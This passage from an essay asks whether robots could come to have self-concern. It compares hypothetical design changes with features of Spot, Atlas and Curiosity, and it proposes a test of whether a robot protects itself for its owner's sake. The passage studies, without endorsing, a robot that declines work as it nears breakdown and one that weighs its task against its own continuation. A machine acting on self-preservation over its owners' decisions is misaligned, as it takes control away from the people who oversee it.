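These considerations make it unlikely that buyers will ask for self-concern, but it could still arise as a side effect of another requirement. A probe that has to work for decades under the ice of a distant moon might need a body that continually repairs its own wear, and the repairs might fail unless the robot keeps finding energy for them. Its existence would then depend on its own activity. The customers would be a few space agencies and perhaps some deep-sea operators. Most of the robot market is in factories, warehouses and other places that technicians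 can easily reach, where buyers spend their money on spare parts and servicing.

### What would count as movement toward self-concern

Some design changes would matter more to self-concern than improving how a robot walks when damaged. The table compares four of them with the closest feature of a robot already in use. Spot's features include charging itself and getting up after a fall, which Boston Dynamics (2023) advertises as working without human intervention.

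| Design change | Closest feature in use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The body decays unless the robot maintains it | Spot charges itself; Atlas swaps its own batteries | A flat battery does the body no lasting harm |
| The robot obtains its own repairs | Atlas has limbs that come off in minutes | People supply and fit the new limbs |
| The robot rests or declines work as it nears breakdown | Spot detects and reports faults | People decide whether it goes on working |
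| The robot weighs damage against its task by a standard that comes from its own continuation | Curiosity's software reduces the load on its wheels | Engineers chose the aim and can turn the software off |

None of these robots fully incorporates any of the four changes. The third would be the easiest to build, since engineers could program a robot to rest when a motor gets too hot. By itself this would mean little, for the same reason that a robot vacuum returning to its charger means little. The first and last changes bear most directly on self-concern, because they would make the robot's existence depend on its own activity and tie its standard of success to that existence. Most customers also have the least use for these two changes.

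Companies publish little about how their software makes decisions, so some products may already include a penalty for wear. A penalty based on repair costs protects the owner's money. An outside tester could check whether a robot protects itself for the owner's benefit by giving its software the information that the owner no longer needs the body, perhaps because a replacement is available. If the robot then stopped protecting itself, the protection had been for the owner. If it continued, the result would be harder to interpret, because a fixed rule would produce the same behavior. Curiosity's traction control, for example, would keep reducing wheel wear on the last day of the mission unless someone switched it off.
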